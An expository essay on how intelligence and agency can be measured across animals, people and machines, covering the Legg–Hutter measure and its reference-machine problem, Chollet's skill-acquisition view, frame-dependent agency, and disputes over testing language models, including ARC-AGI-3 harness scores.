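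Dung's preference for learning over inheritance raises the same suspicion. Monarch butterflies migrate across a continent, but Dung wouldn't count this as planning if they inherit the whole routine, because he requires some of it to be learned. Humans have to learn most of what they do, so we naturally think highly of learning. A better reason to value learning is that it can help animals achieve their own goals. Desmond and Haslam describe ground squirrels that freeze when in danger, which hides them from predators that notice movement. The same squirrels freeze in front of cars. A squirrel that could learn to run from cars would be better at staying alive, which is a goal squirrels have whether or not anyone admires learning.

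Intentionality is the hardest dimension to defend in this way. Dung takes it from philosophers writing about human action, and humans are his only sure example. He leaves open whether a creature could have reasons of its own without reflecting on them. If it could, his test would miss some agents that act for reasons, as Okrent thought a hunting lion does. But a dimension modeled on humans is less of a problem in a profile than in a definition, because a lion that scores nothing for reflection keeps its scores on the other dimensions, whereas a definition of agency that required reflection would exclude it altogether.

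Giving up an overall ranking makes some comparisons and decisions harder. Chai and Railton themselves speak of higher and lower profiles, which works well for comparing a larva with a person but not for comparing a larva with the vacuum cleaner. People who have to choose which animals to protect first, or which machines to supervise most closely, must decide how much each capacity matters for their purpose. For example, a zookeeper who wants to prevent escapes can rank the animals by planning and efficacy, and ignore whether any of them reflects on its reasons.

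Holm and Banerjee (2024) argue in *Intelligence in animals, humans and machines* that dogs are much better than we are with sounds and smells, and that we outperform them partly because we chose the tasks. To compare two systems, we have to say which tasks we care about. A single scale for every possible agent would have to weigh all those tasks independently of what humans care about.

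## A single scale for every agent: the Legg–Hutter measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a single measure of intelligence for people, dogs, flies, robots and programs without bodies. They didn't think existing tests could provide one. An IQ score only compares a person with other people. Animal tests tend to suit human senses, though rats, for example, learn some relationships much more easily by smell. So Legg and Hutter collected experts' definitions of intelligence and looked for what the definitions had in common. They concluded that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned this into a formula.

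### The formula

In this framework an agent is anything that receives signals and sends signals back, and an environment is whatever it exchanges them with. In each round the environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, sees how they land, and wins a dollar if she was right. If the coins are fair, she does best by always guessing one head, which wins half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change her guess. Legg and Hutter use rewards because we can't explain a task to a rat or to most machines, but we can reward them for doing it.

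The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, which isn't true of a long random string. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024.

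There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. If an IQ test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. We would still mark 58 wrong, because a much simpler rule fits the same evidence.

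The razor doesn't always lead to success. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" He gives you the note if you say yes and keeps it if you say no. By the thirteenth note any sensible person will say yes, but the man has decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent person who hasn't noticed the pattern may say no and survive. The formula allows for such cases by averaging over all environments. A program for the game with the shooting has to include that exception, so it is normally longer than a program for the same game without it, and the formula gives the game with the shooting less weight.

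On this measure Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, has very little intelligence. Chess is a fairly complex environment, so it has a small weight, and Deep Blue is useless in other environments. A program that just kept a table of which actions had led to reward would score higher, because it could exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, has the highest score. It considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with the evidence, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

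### No favoured species

Legg and Hutter call their measure "in no way anthropocentric", and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) also describes it as non-anthropocentric. The formula has no terms for senses, limbs or materials. It covers all computable environments, not just those that people find interesting, and weights them by program length. All general models of computation proposed so far can compute the same things, so Legg and Hutter considered computation fundamental rather than a product of culture. They also accepted that humans might not score very well. Much of the human brain processes information from human sense organs, and they wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning programs.

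The measure assumes that the agent pursues the reward. An extraterrestrial might not care about our rewards, just as the elephants may not have cared about the paint. Before we could test the creature that stops leaks with a magnetic field, we would have to find out what it wanted. If we guessed wrong, it would get a low score however clever it was. Legg and Hutter admit that the universe doesn't contain rewards for particular agents, and that a reward is an interpretation of the state of the world. They suggest that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system to interpret that state, but we would still need to know which goals to give it.

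Legg and Hutter also don't consider how an agent achieves its results. Block argued that an enormous table of questions and answers, much like Millière and Rathkopf's table of memorised sums, could pass for an intelligent speaker without having any intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that if such a table did well in a huge range of environments, it would be intelligent by definition, however wasteful it was. This avoids any bias towards human ways of thinking, but it accepts as intelligent a kind of system that Block thought a theory of mind should exclude.

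### The same agents on another machine

The length of a program depends on the language we write it in. We could describe chess in a few symbols in a language with a built-in command for it, but might need pages in another. Legg and Hutter therefore have to choose a reference machine, a universal computer whose programs' lengths they measure. Suppose there were only three environments, with unrealistically low complexities, and two possible reference machines, X and Y.

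| | A's expected reward | B's expected reward | Weight on machine X | Weight on machine Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1/2 (1 bit) | 1/8 (3 bits) |
| Maze | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/4 (2 bits) | 1/2 (1 bit) |
| Coin game | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/8 (3 bits) | 1/4 (2 bits) |
| A's score | | | 0.525 | 0.2625 |
| B's score | | | 0.45 | 0.6375 |

On machine X, A scores 0.45 for the lever, 0.05 for the maze and 0.025 for the coin game. Its total of 0.525 is higher than B's 0.45. On machine Y, B's total is more than twice A's. The agents and environments are the same, but the lever is harder to describe on Y than on X.

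A change of machine can matter only so much. If a program lets Y imitate X, no environment's complexity can be greater on Y than on X by more than the program's length. Legg and Hutter mention this limit as some protection, but it doesn't protect rankings much. Suppose each machine needs a ten-bit program to imitate the other. One environment's weight might then fall by a factor of 1,024 while another's rose by the same factor. A ranking would be certain to survive the change only if one agent's score was more than about a million times the other's.

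### What Leike and Hutter proved

Hutter later helped show how serious the problem is. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study a version of the measure that discounts later rewards. They consider any suitable weighting that gives every computable environment some weight, and obtain such weightings by changing the reference machine. AIXI gets the highest possible score if we build and score it with the same weighting, but it may do very badly if the weightings differ.

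Leike and Hutter prove that, for any weighting used for scoring, we could build AIXI with a different weighting that brings its score as close as we like to the minimum. They also prove that changing the scoring weighting instead could give the same AIXI a score of almost 0 and some other agent almost 1. For any policy a computer could follow, including doing nothing, some scoring weighting gives it a score as close as we like to the maximum.

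Their proof uses a "dogmatic prior", which gives most of the agent's belief to one particular environment. This environment behaves normally until the agent acts, and then never pays a reward again. Suppose the agent gives this environment 10/11 of its belief and the ordinary mixture of environments the remaining 1/11. If it acts, it can expect a reward of at most 1/11, or about 0.09, because the first environment would pay nothing. So if it expects more than 0.1 from doing nothing, it will do nothing. It will also never discover that acting wouldn't end its rewards, because until it acts, everything it sees fits the first environment as well as the ordinary ones.

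A system that only makes predictions doesn't have this problem. It finds out after each guess whether it was right, so a bad choice of machine causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. But an agent learns mainly about the actions it takes, and a strong enough prejudice can keep it from ever taking the action that would prove the prejudice wrong.

Leike and Hutter also consider a ranking without weights, like Dung's, on which one agent beats another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. They prove that no agent beats another in this way when all computable environments are included, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards exactly what that agent would do and gives no reward for anything else. So if two agents' expected rewards differ in any environment, each agent scores higher than the other under some weighting.

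### Choosing a simple machine

The best reply to these results is that nobody would choose such a strange machine. Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that rankings could change with the machine, and they suggested using a simple one, for example by limiting its number of states and symbols. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents. They also said that the order of their simple agents, such as the program with a table, was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. One of these machines makes every policy equally good for an agent with a finite lifetime, but all its programs are longer than that lifetime, which may be very long.

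But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. If we required that the chosen machine and some standard machine each need only a short program to imitate the other, we would still have to choose the standard machine, as Leike and Hutter point out. The rule might also allow some bad choices, because the programs for their dogmatic machine needn't be very long if the policy it favours is simple, as doing nothing is. They also describe Markus Müller's attempt to identify natural machines by how likely one machine is to simulate another, which failed because the stable set of probabilities he was looking for doesn't exist.

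The same problem affected Minsky's search for the simplest ideas, since counting may come early in Turing's notation and late in another. Extraterrestrials might have a machine that seemed obviously simple to them and very strange to us. We could compare two agents on every machine that anyone seriously considers simple, and rank them only if the result is the same each time. On all of these machines, an agent that learns from its rewards would probably beat one that acts at random. Many other pairs would have no ranking, so we would have to give up a single scale, but the remaining comparisons would be much more trustworthy.

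### Are simple worlds more likely?

Agreeing on a reference machine would not settle why simple environments should count for more. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They say that "simplicity" is vague, that people interpret it in very different ways, and that superintelligent machines might disagree about it too. They also know of no serious reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Nature seems to contain both simplicity and complexity, since particles make up molecules and molecules make up mammals.

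Dominitz and Manski study missing data. In one large American survey, more than 40 per cent of people don't answer questions about income. The easiest assumption is that these people earn about as much as similar people who do answer. Interviewing ten times as many people wouldn't show whether this is true, because the incomes of those who don't answer would still be unknown. Dominitz and Manski think researchers often make this assumption without good grounds, and should instead make a weaker one and report a range of possible incomes. So a good decision-maker may sometimes do better by keeping several hypotheses than by settling on the simplest one that fits.

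The charge of vagueness is not quite fair to Legg and Hutter, since the length of a program is definite once we have chosen a machine. Unequal weights are also unavoidable, because equal weights on an infinite list of environments can't add up to 1. However, this doesn't tell us which environments should have the largest weights. Dominitz and Manski discuss a more modest defence of Occam's razor from the theory of machine learning, on which preferring simple hypotheses is a good way to learn even if the truth isn't simple. That could justify how a learner chooses hypotheses, but it would not show that an agent deserves more credit for succeeding in a simple world than in a complicated one.

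We could keep the formula without answering them by treating the weights as part of the design of a test rather than as probabilities that the world is one way or another. The score would then measure how well an agent does when we reward it, on average, for using Occam's razor. That would be reasonable to measure, but it would be a choice about what to value.

### People and a simple program

Nobody can calculate the Legg–Hutter score exactly, because no program can work out the complexity of every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested sampling environments and using a measure of complexity that also counts how long a program takes to run. José Hernández-Orallo had already used such a measure for his C-Test, which asks people to continue sequences of letters. An easy question is "a, d, g, j", where the answer is "m". A harder one is "a, a, z, c, y, e, x", where the answer is "g", because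 the sequence alternates between one series that goes backwards from "a" one letter at a time and another that goes forwards from "a" two letters at a time. Each question has one explanation much simpler than the others, which makes the choice of reference machine less important. But both questions rely on alphabetical order, which an extraterrestrial might not know even if it were excellent at finding patterns.

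In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and others gave an interactive test to people and to Q-learning, a simple program that learns from experience how much reward to expect from each action. Both had to move between connected cells in a small artificial world, where one object left rewards and another left penalties. Q-learning did about as well as the people, who used an interface made for them. The researchers thought the result raised questions about the test, including whether environments should be drawn from a universal distribution.

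Most of us would agree with them, since the people could do many things that Q-learning could not, such as cook a meal. The test gave them little chance to use language, general knowledge or an understanding of other people. But if we reject the result because it ranks people too low, we are using humans to correct a scale that was meant to be independent of them. Legg and Hutter had acknowledged that such a result might be true. A better reason to doubt it would be that the worlds were too small to distinguish good learners from mediocre ones. We could check this by giving people and Q-learning the same kind of test in larger worlds. If Q-learning still kept up, we would have to accept the result.

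### Stating the range of tasks

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC puzzles, proposed instead to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it has had. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because it may come from built-in knowledge or an enormous amount of practice. A measure of efficiency must specify a range of tasks, and Chollet thought it legitimate to choose the tasks that matter to human beings, as long as we say that we have done so.

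Suppose a child and a chess program each learn a new board game. The program wins more games, but only after a million rounds of practice, while the child has played ten. On Chollet's view, the child may well be more intelligent at learning board games. We can't conclude that she would be better at learning to find her way by smell, because we didn't include that in our range of tasks. A researcher who studies octopuses could choose a range with more tasks involving jars, crabs and narrow gaps, and her results would be just as objective as Chollet's.

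In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) counts a system as intelligent if its results are good enough, even if it learns slowly or not at all. But Ng also thinks intelligence is specific to a particular kind of task. After 15 to 30 days of training, pigeons can classify images of breast tissue as cancerous or healthy with up to 95 per cent accuracy, and the combined answers of four pigeons were about as good as those of specialists. The pigeons are very good at this task, but that doesn't make them as intelligent as doctors. Ng adds that Legg and Hutter's definition is hard to apply to a system that makes pictures, which may have no clear goal or environment.

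Chollet's approach makes the human standard much easier to criticise, although it doesn't give us a universal scale. If someone says that people are more intelligent than octopuses, we can ask for the list of tasks and dispute what is on it. With the Legg–Hutter measure, the corresponding choice is built into the reference machine, where it is harder to see.

### Is human intelligence general?

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued in public about whether humans have general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun told a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He thinks people use the term for human-level intelligence, which only appears general. Hassabis replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence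 with universal intelligence. He said that brains are "extremely general".

LeCun and colleagues later set out his side in a paper. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, they argue that evolution has made human intelligence highly specialised and that we fail to notice because we can't perceive our own blind spots. They say that even under ideal conditions a human brain could handle only an infinitesimal fraction of possible problems. They also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no single algorithm can be the best at every problem.

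An example shows why the claim about possible problems is true. Suppose a panel has thirty switches, and a rule determines whether a lamp is on or off for each of the roughly one billion settings. Nearly all possible rules have no pattern that would let us write them down in much less space than the full list of a billion answers. Learning that list at one answer a second would take 34 years nonstop. So almost every rule for this panel is too long for any human to learn, and the problem gets worse with more switches.

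Hassabis can accept all this. If general intelligence doesn't mean universal intelligence, a brain can be general without being able to learn patternless rules. No other learner of reasonable size could learn most of them either. Legg and Hutter similarly say the No Free Lunch theorem doesn't apply to their measure because they don't weight all environments equally. On their scale, each patternless rule has such a tiny weight that failing to learn it barely lowers an agent's score.

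Their disagreement is therefore partly about which problems to count. LeCun is right if we count every possible problem equally, but Hassabis has a good case if we count only problems with some structure that a learner could discover, since people have learned to do many things for which evolution can't have prepared them, such as designing microchips. LeCun and his colleagues also make a factual claim, that there are problems worth solving that human beings can't solve and don't notice. This is harder to assess because, like Nagel's nine-year-olds, we can't list what we will never understand. We might find out by building machines with abilities very different from ours and seeing whether they regularly solve important problems of kinds we had never considered.

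In the paper's main example, LeCun and his colleagues say that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, because computers are far better. This shows that human skill at chess has a low ceiling, but it doesn't show that chess is a blind spot, since people invented the game and built the computers that beat Carlsen. The proposed replacement for general intelligence also relies at least partly on a human range of tasks. It is an intelligence that can learn to exceed us at anything important that we can do, and fill the gaps where we can do nothing, so someone still has to decide what is important.

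### Choosing what counts as an agent

So far we have assumed that we know which things are agents and only need to rank them. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether something is an agent depends on the frame of reference we choose. They use four conditions, taken largely from Barandiaran and colleagues. An agent must be distinct from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adjust what it does in pursuit of that goal. They claim that we can't tell whether something meets any of these conditions without first choosing a frame.

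The boundary of an agent may depend on what we want to explain. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we may treat as part of the person or as part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing with it. It can also be hard to say where an action comes from. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, we don't usually say that the wall acted, because the energy came from elsewhere. But in a formal model of causes, whether something counts as an agent can depend on which variables we include.

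Goals are even easier to find, because we can describe anything that does something as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. A rock might have the goal of rolling downhill or, as Abel and colleagues suggest, of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. To exclude such goals, we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. We also need to decide what counts as adjusting. A program that always makes the same move in the same position responds to the board, so we could call it adaptive. We could also say that it follows a fixed rule and never adapts.

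The disagreement about the program may be only about the word "adaptive", since two people who disagree about whether it adapts may still agree about every move it will ever make. The choice of a boundary is more interesting because it can affect the calculations. Abel and colleagues cite a proof that moving the line between a learning program and its environment can change some important quantities, including which policy is best.

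They admit that their argument is philosophical, and that nobody has yet precisely defined these frames or formally proved that agency depends on them. They also leave open how to choose a frame.

### Relative but not arbitrary

An answer can depend on a frame of reference without being arbitrary, although Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. If a woman walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour in a train doing 100, her speed is 5 relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the track. Both figures are correct, and 60 would be wrong in either frame. Adding the train's speed converts the first figure into the second, and people in both frames will agree about whether she reaches the dining car.

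Judgements about intelligence are like this in some ways. Once we have chosen a reference machine, an agent's score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But some facts about motion, such as her reaching the dining car, hold in every frame, whereas no ranking of agents holds under every weighting that Leike and Hutter consider, apart from ties between agents that do equally well in every environment. A ranking would therefore be arbitrary unless we had reasons for ruling some weightings out.

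We often do have reasons to choose some kinds of task over others, because we want to know something in particular. Ng says that this choice is pragmatic rather than arbitrary, since some kinds are more useful to study in a given environment. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) takes a similar view of definitions, drawn from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Zoologists stopped counting whales as fish because they had found a more useful concept, one that kept most of the old examples and let them say more that was true, not because they had discovered that everyone had been using the word "fish" incorrectly. For Carnap, such a definition is more or less satisfactory, not right or wrong. Chen thinks we should judge definitions of intelligence in the same way, by how close they are to ordinary usage and how exact, fruitful and simple they are.

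Usefulness gives us a reason to treat a lion as an agent and a rock as an object. A fallen tree will stop a rolling rock, but a hunting lion will probably go around it. We can predict this from knowing that she wants the buffalo, without knowing anything about her muscles, whereas attributing a goal to the rock adds nothing to what we can predict from gravity. Dennett's approach would lead to the same choice, and Abel and colleagues mention it as one possible principle for selecting frames.

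Humans aren't the only creatures that need to predict what others will do, so choosing a frame because it is useful to us doesn't necessarily bring back the human standard. A crab that treated an octopus like drifting seaweed would soon be eaten. Even if it has no concept of a goal, it needs to respond to the octopus as something that will follow it and try another way into its hiding place. Any creature that hunts or has to escape from hunters will have a similar reason to distinguish things that pursue it from things that drift. So we might expect very different minds to agree that quite a few things are agents, though they would probably disagree about others.

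Some things may also settle part of the frame themselves. We have to decide whether a thermostat includes the boiler. A living cell maintains its own membrane and dies if the membrane fails, so its boundary affects the cell whether or not anyone is studying it. Barandiaran's account of agency relies on processes of this kind. Abel and colleagues could reply that we have still chosen to care about self-maintenance, and that a different choice would give a different boundary. That is true, but a biologist who ignored the membrane would struggle to explain how the cell stays alive.

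Sometimes two frames are equally useful. We may best explain how an octopus's arm pulls away from a pinch by treating the arm as a separate system, and how the octopus opens a jar by treating the whole animal as a single system. If someone asks how many agents there really are, we may have nothing to add to these two explanations.

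## Language models judged by human tests

A language model, which is a neural network trained to predict text, can take a university entrance exam without any changes to the wording. Psychologists who tested gibbons and elephants, by contrast, had to take the animals' hands and trunks into account. Because the exam needs no rewording, it is easy to forget that a test written for people may make extra demands on a machine or assume abilities the machine lacks.

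### Performance and competence

Performance is how well a system does on a task, and competence is the ability the task is supposed to reveal. The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Millière and Rathkopf mention a student who does well only by copying from her neighbour, and another who knows the subject but does badly because he panics. But they don't want to assume that a machine knows anything, so they define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions.

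Judgments of ability depend heavily on what we count as ideal conditions. A man who can't do long division will get every answer right if we let him phone an accountant. Ideal conditions should remove obstacles to using an ability without supplying the ability itself.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that researchers had neglected this distinction when they compared people with machines. He asked for "species-fair" comparisons, like those that psychologists try to make between people and animals. His examples come from image recognition. A program may label a meaningless pattern a starfish, while people say that it is nothing at all. But the program had to choose from a fixed list of labels that didn't include "nothing at all". When people had to choose from the program's labels, they picked the program's answer far more often than chance would predict. The original comparison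 therefore hadn't shown that people and programs see the pattern differently, though the later result doesn't show that they see it in the same way.

A fair comparison may therefore require treating humans and models differently, or treating them the same where researchers had overlooked a difference. Millière and Rathkopf think that people who study language models are quick to say that a good score may not reflect competence, but much slower to say that a bad score may not reflect a lack of it.

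### A made-up alphabet

In a March 2026 article in *Computational Linguistics*, Millière and Rathkopf call the first of the two biases they describe auxiliary oversight. This is the assumption that a model that fails a test of some competence must lack that competence. Something else may have caused the failure, as holding a stick may have done for the elephants.

One example concerns analogies between strings of letters. If ABC changes to ABE, then MNO should change to MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Taylor Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that language models did as well as or better than the average person on such puzzles. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then tried puzzles that used a scrambled alphabet. If the alphabet begins M, T, B, R, K, D and MTB changes to MTK, then TBR should change to TBD, because D comes two places after R. The models did worse on these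 puzzles, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general competence at analogy.

Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles also require counting along an unfamiliar alphabet, which the models did badly unless they could run a computer program to help. People have to count too, but they can point to each letter of the printed alphabet as they go. Counting may therefore make the puzzles much harder for a model but only slightly harder for a person.

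Millière and Rathkopf hold that a demand of this kind excuses a failure if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability we want to test. An experiment can settle the first condition by giving the model a way to count and seeing whether its score recovers. The second condition needs an argument. Someone who sees that the last letter should move two places, but miscounts, has understood the analogy. Someone who has only noticed that Q often comes soon after O might solve the ordinary puzzle without understanding the analogy. A model with a counting program still has to work out what to count, so if it does well, it has probably worked out the analogy itself.

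A model may also fail a test because it can't do enough computation before answering. Many people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads but can do it easily on paper. Similarly, a language model often does much better if it can write out intermediate steps instead of answering at once. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing without writing anything. They gave it a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the [blank] were too big. Given the same sentence, the same model favoured "jars" after a few rounds of processing and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more rounds.

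If we allow unlimited time, almost any system that can try answers one after another and recognise the right one will look competent. So we need to say how much processing we allow, just as we say that a student passed a three-hour exam.

### Another way to add

The second bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that a model has no general competence if it succeeds by a method unlike ours, however good its results are. Millière and Rathkopf's main example is a network that has learned a general but unfamiliar way to add, as opposed to a table of memorised sums. Researchers have studied a real network that contained something like both the general method and the memorised sums.

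Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, which works like a clock face, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network first memorised the sums in its training set. It then developed a general method, which treats numbers as angles around a circle and combines them using trigonometry. For a time the memorised answers interfered with this method, and the network did badly on sums it hadn't seen until those answers faded. Anyone who judged the network by its score during that period would have missed a competence it already had. It would also have been chauvinistic to reject the network later because its method isn't how children are taught to add.

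But a different method can sometimes mean a different competence. The network learned to add on only one clock. It has no way to work out nine plus five on a clock with thirteen hours, whereas a child who understands why we start again after twelve can work out that the answer is one. The network's failure on such sums, not its use of angles, shows that it can't do clock arithmetic in general.

This suggests that two methods are different competences when they give different results in cases the competence should cover. The table of sums and the general method agree on every sum in the table but differ on sums outside it. If they gave the same results in every relevant case, it would be hard to say what one adder had that the other lacked. People may still disagree about which cases are relevant, so they have to state the range of tasks they mean, as Chollet argued about intelligence.

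A defender of the human standard might answer that adding involves more than getting sums right. A person who can add can usually also explain why we carry the one, or notice that a shopkeeper's total is far too high, and the network can do neither. But these are separate abilities that we can test for. Examiners seldom test pupils for them, because most pupils who can do the sums can do some of the rest as well. With a machine, one ability is much weaker evidence of another.

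Researchers can also look inside a network to see which method it uses, and Millière and Rathkopf recommend this as a check on both biases. But they warn that someone who searches a large network for a familiar procedure may find one that contributes little to what the network does, and then conclude that the network thinks as we do.

### Do models know what is grammatical?

Two groups of researchers tested the grammatical abilities of some of the same models, using some of the same sentences, and reached opposite conclusions. Vittoria Dentella and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people and three of OpenAI's models whether various sentences were grammatical. The people did better, especially at spotting ungrammatical sentences, while the models tended to answer yes regardless of the sentence. When the researchers repeated a question, people mostly gave the same answer, but the models often changed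 theirs. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't recognize the limits of grammar as well as people can.

Jennifer Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assigned to pairs of sentences differing in one respect, such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". The grammatical sentence nearly always had the higher probability. Hu and colleagues concluded that the models had strong and human-like grammatical abilities, which Dentella's method of asking for a verdict had hidden.

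Dentella's group then re-examined Hu's figures one sentence at a time. They argued that if the probabilities reflect grammar, some cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off classified only 60 per cent of sentences correctly for one model and 58 per cent for another, about the same as when the models had answered questions. For 13 other models, accuracy was between 55 and 61 per cent.

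Both results can be true of the same model. Researchers measure how unexpected a sentence is by its surprisal, which rises by one bit each time the sentence's probability halves. Suppose a model gives four sentences these surprisals.

| Sentence | Grammatical? | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Every child has studied | Yes | 20 |
| Every child have studied | No | 26 |
| The vicar's ocelot has sneezed | Yes | 45 |
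| The vicar's ocelot have sneezed | No | 51 |

The model gets both pairs right, and in each pair the grammatical mistake adds 6 bits of surprisal. But no cut-off classifies all four sentences correctly, because the correct sentence about the ocelot is much less likely than the incorrect one about the child. Most of a sentence's surprisal comes from its length and the rarity of its words. Comparing nearly identical sentences cancels these out, which is why Hu's group used pairs. The failure to find a cut-off therefore shows that we can't judge grammaticality from probability alone, not that the models are insensitive to grammar.

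Dentella's group also objected that success with pairs needn't involve grammar. The models may prefer "child has" to "child have" because it appeared more often in their training text. Researchers can test this with sentences in which the subject and the verb are far apart. Yair Lakretz and colleagues used clauses nested inside other clauses, and found that people beat the models. But only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. It is difficult to explain that result by how often two words appear together.

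Dentella's side also complained of a double standard, because people had to judge single sentences while the models got credit for comparing two. Judging a sentence is also very easy for people, so the researchers saw no reason to treat it as a heavy demand that excuses a model's failure. Millière and Rathkopf would reply that a task that is easy for people may be hard for a system built differently. They side with Hu on this kind of test, because stating a verdict about a sentence is a different ability from following the rules of grammar, as when a four-year-old says "the dogs are barking" without being able to explain what makes it correct.

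That seems right, but it also means that Hu's results didn't refute the claim made by Dentella and colleagues, which was about judging sentences. A teacher who wanted a model to mark homework would care about that ability. The two groups drew opposite conclusions partly because Dentella's tested whether the models could report on grammar, while Hu's tested whether they were sensitive to it. They also used "human-like" differently. A model that followed every rule of English and couldn't answer a simple question about any of them would have much of our competence but would not be very like us.

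Hu's group also gave the questions to two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which beat the human participants. Dentella's group pointed out that the sentences were online by then, so the models might have seen them in training. They also objected to the marking. The models were supposed to answer C for correct or N for incorrect, but Hu's group counted as right an answer made up of a sentence about meeting John and Karen followed by the letter C. All these models are now several years old, so the dispute is more useful for learning how to test a model than for judging what current models can do.

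### Two scores for one model

The way researchers run a test can matter as much as the tasks in it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded. The games come without instructions, so players must work out the controls and the goal by experiment. The score reflects how few actions a player needs compared with people. A language model plays through a harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, the foundation reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

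The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward any notes the model saves. The other harness, Provider Adapter, uses the model maker's own features for managing long tasks. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one step to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long.

OpenAI had complained about this in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again after each move. With both settings changed, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and produced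 a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize says it keeps the standard harness because it believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under these conditions, and because a shared interface lets people compare models from different companies. When the benchmark came out in March, The Decoder reported that the foundation also wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the people who build a system around it for a particular task. The model Opus 4.6 had scored 97.1% on one game with a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

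The worry about hand-made harnesses hardly applies to Astra's higher score, because OpenAI didn't design the features behind it for these games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that any developer can use them. A better reason to prefer the standard harness is that it allows a fair comparison between companies. People widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol had used the standard harness. TNW says the like-for-like comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%.

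ARC Prize says it tries to use exactly the same procedure for every test-taker, human or machine. But the people could remember why they had made their earlier moves. The harness that preserves a model's reasoning seems closer to their situation in this respect, though it isn't an exact match, because a condensed record may keep more than a person would remember.

The foundation's results also suggest that Astra lacked continuity more than hard thinking. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning setting at "none", but only 62.7% with the standard harness and the setting at maximum. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

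A language model only turns text into more text, so Astra can't play a game without a harness, the software that shows it the board. Even the standard score therefore doesn't measure Astra by itself. The 99.9% score is better evidence of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, because losing one's train of thought after every move is an obstacle that has little to do with learning. The 62.7% score is better evidence of whether it can also decide what to write down for a later self that will have forgotten everything else, which is a real ability that would impress us in a person with severe amnesia.

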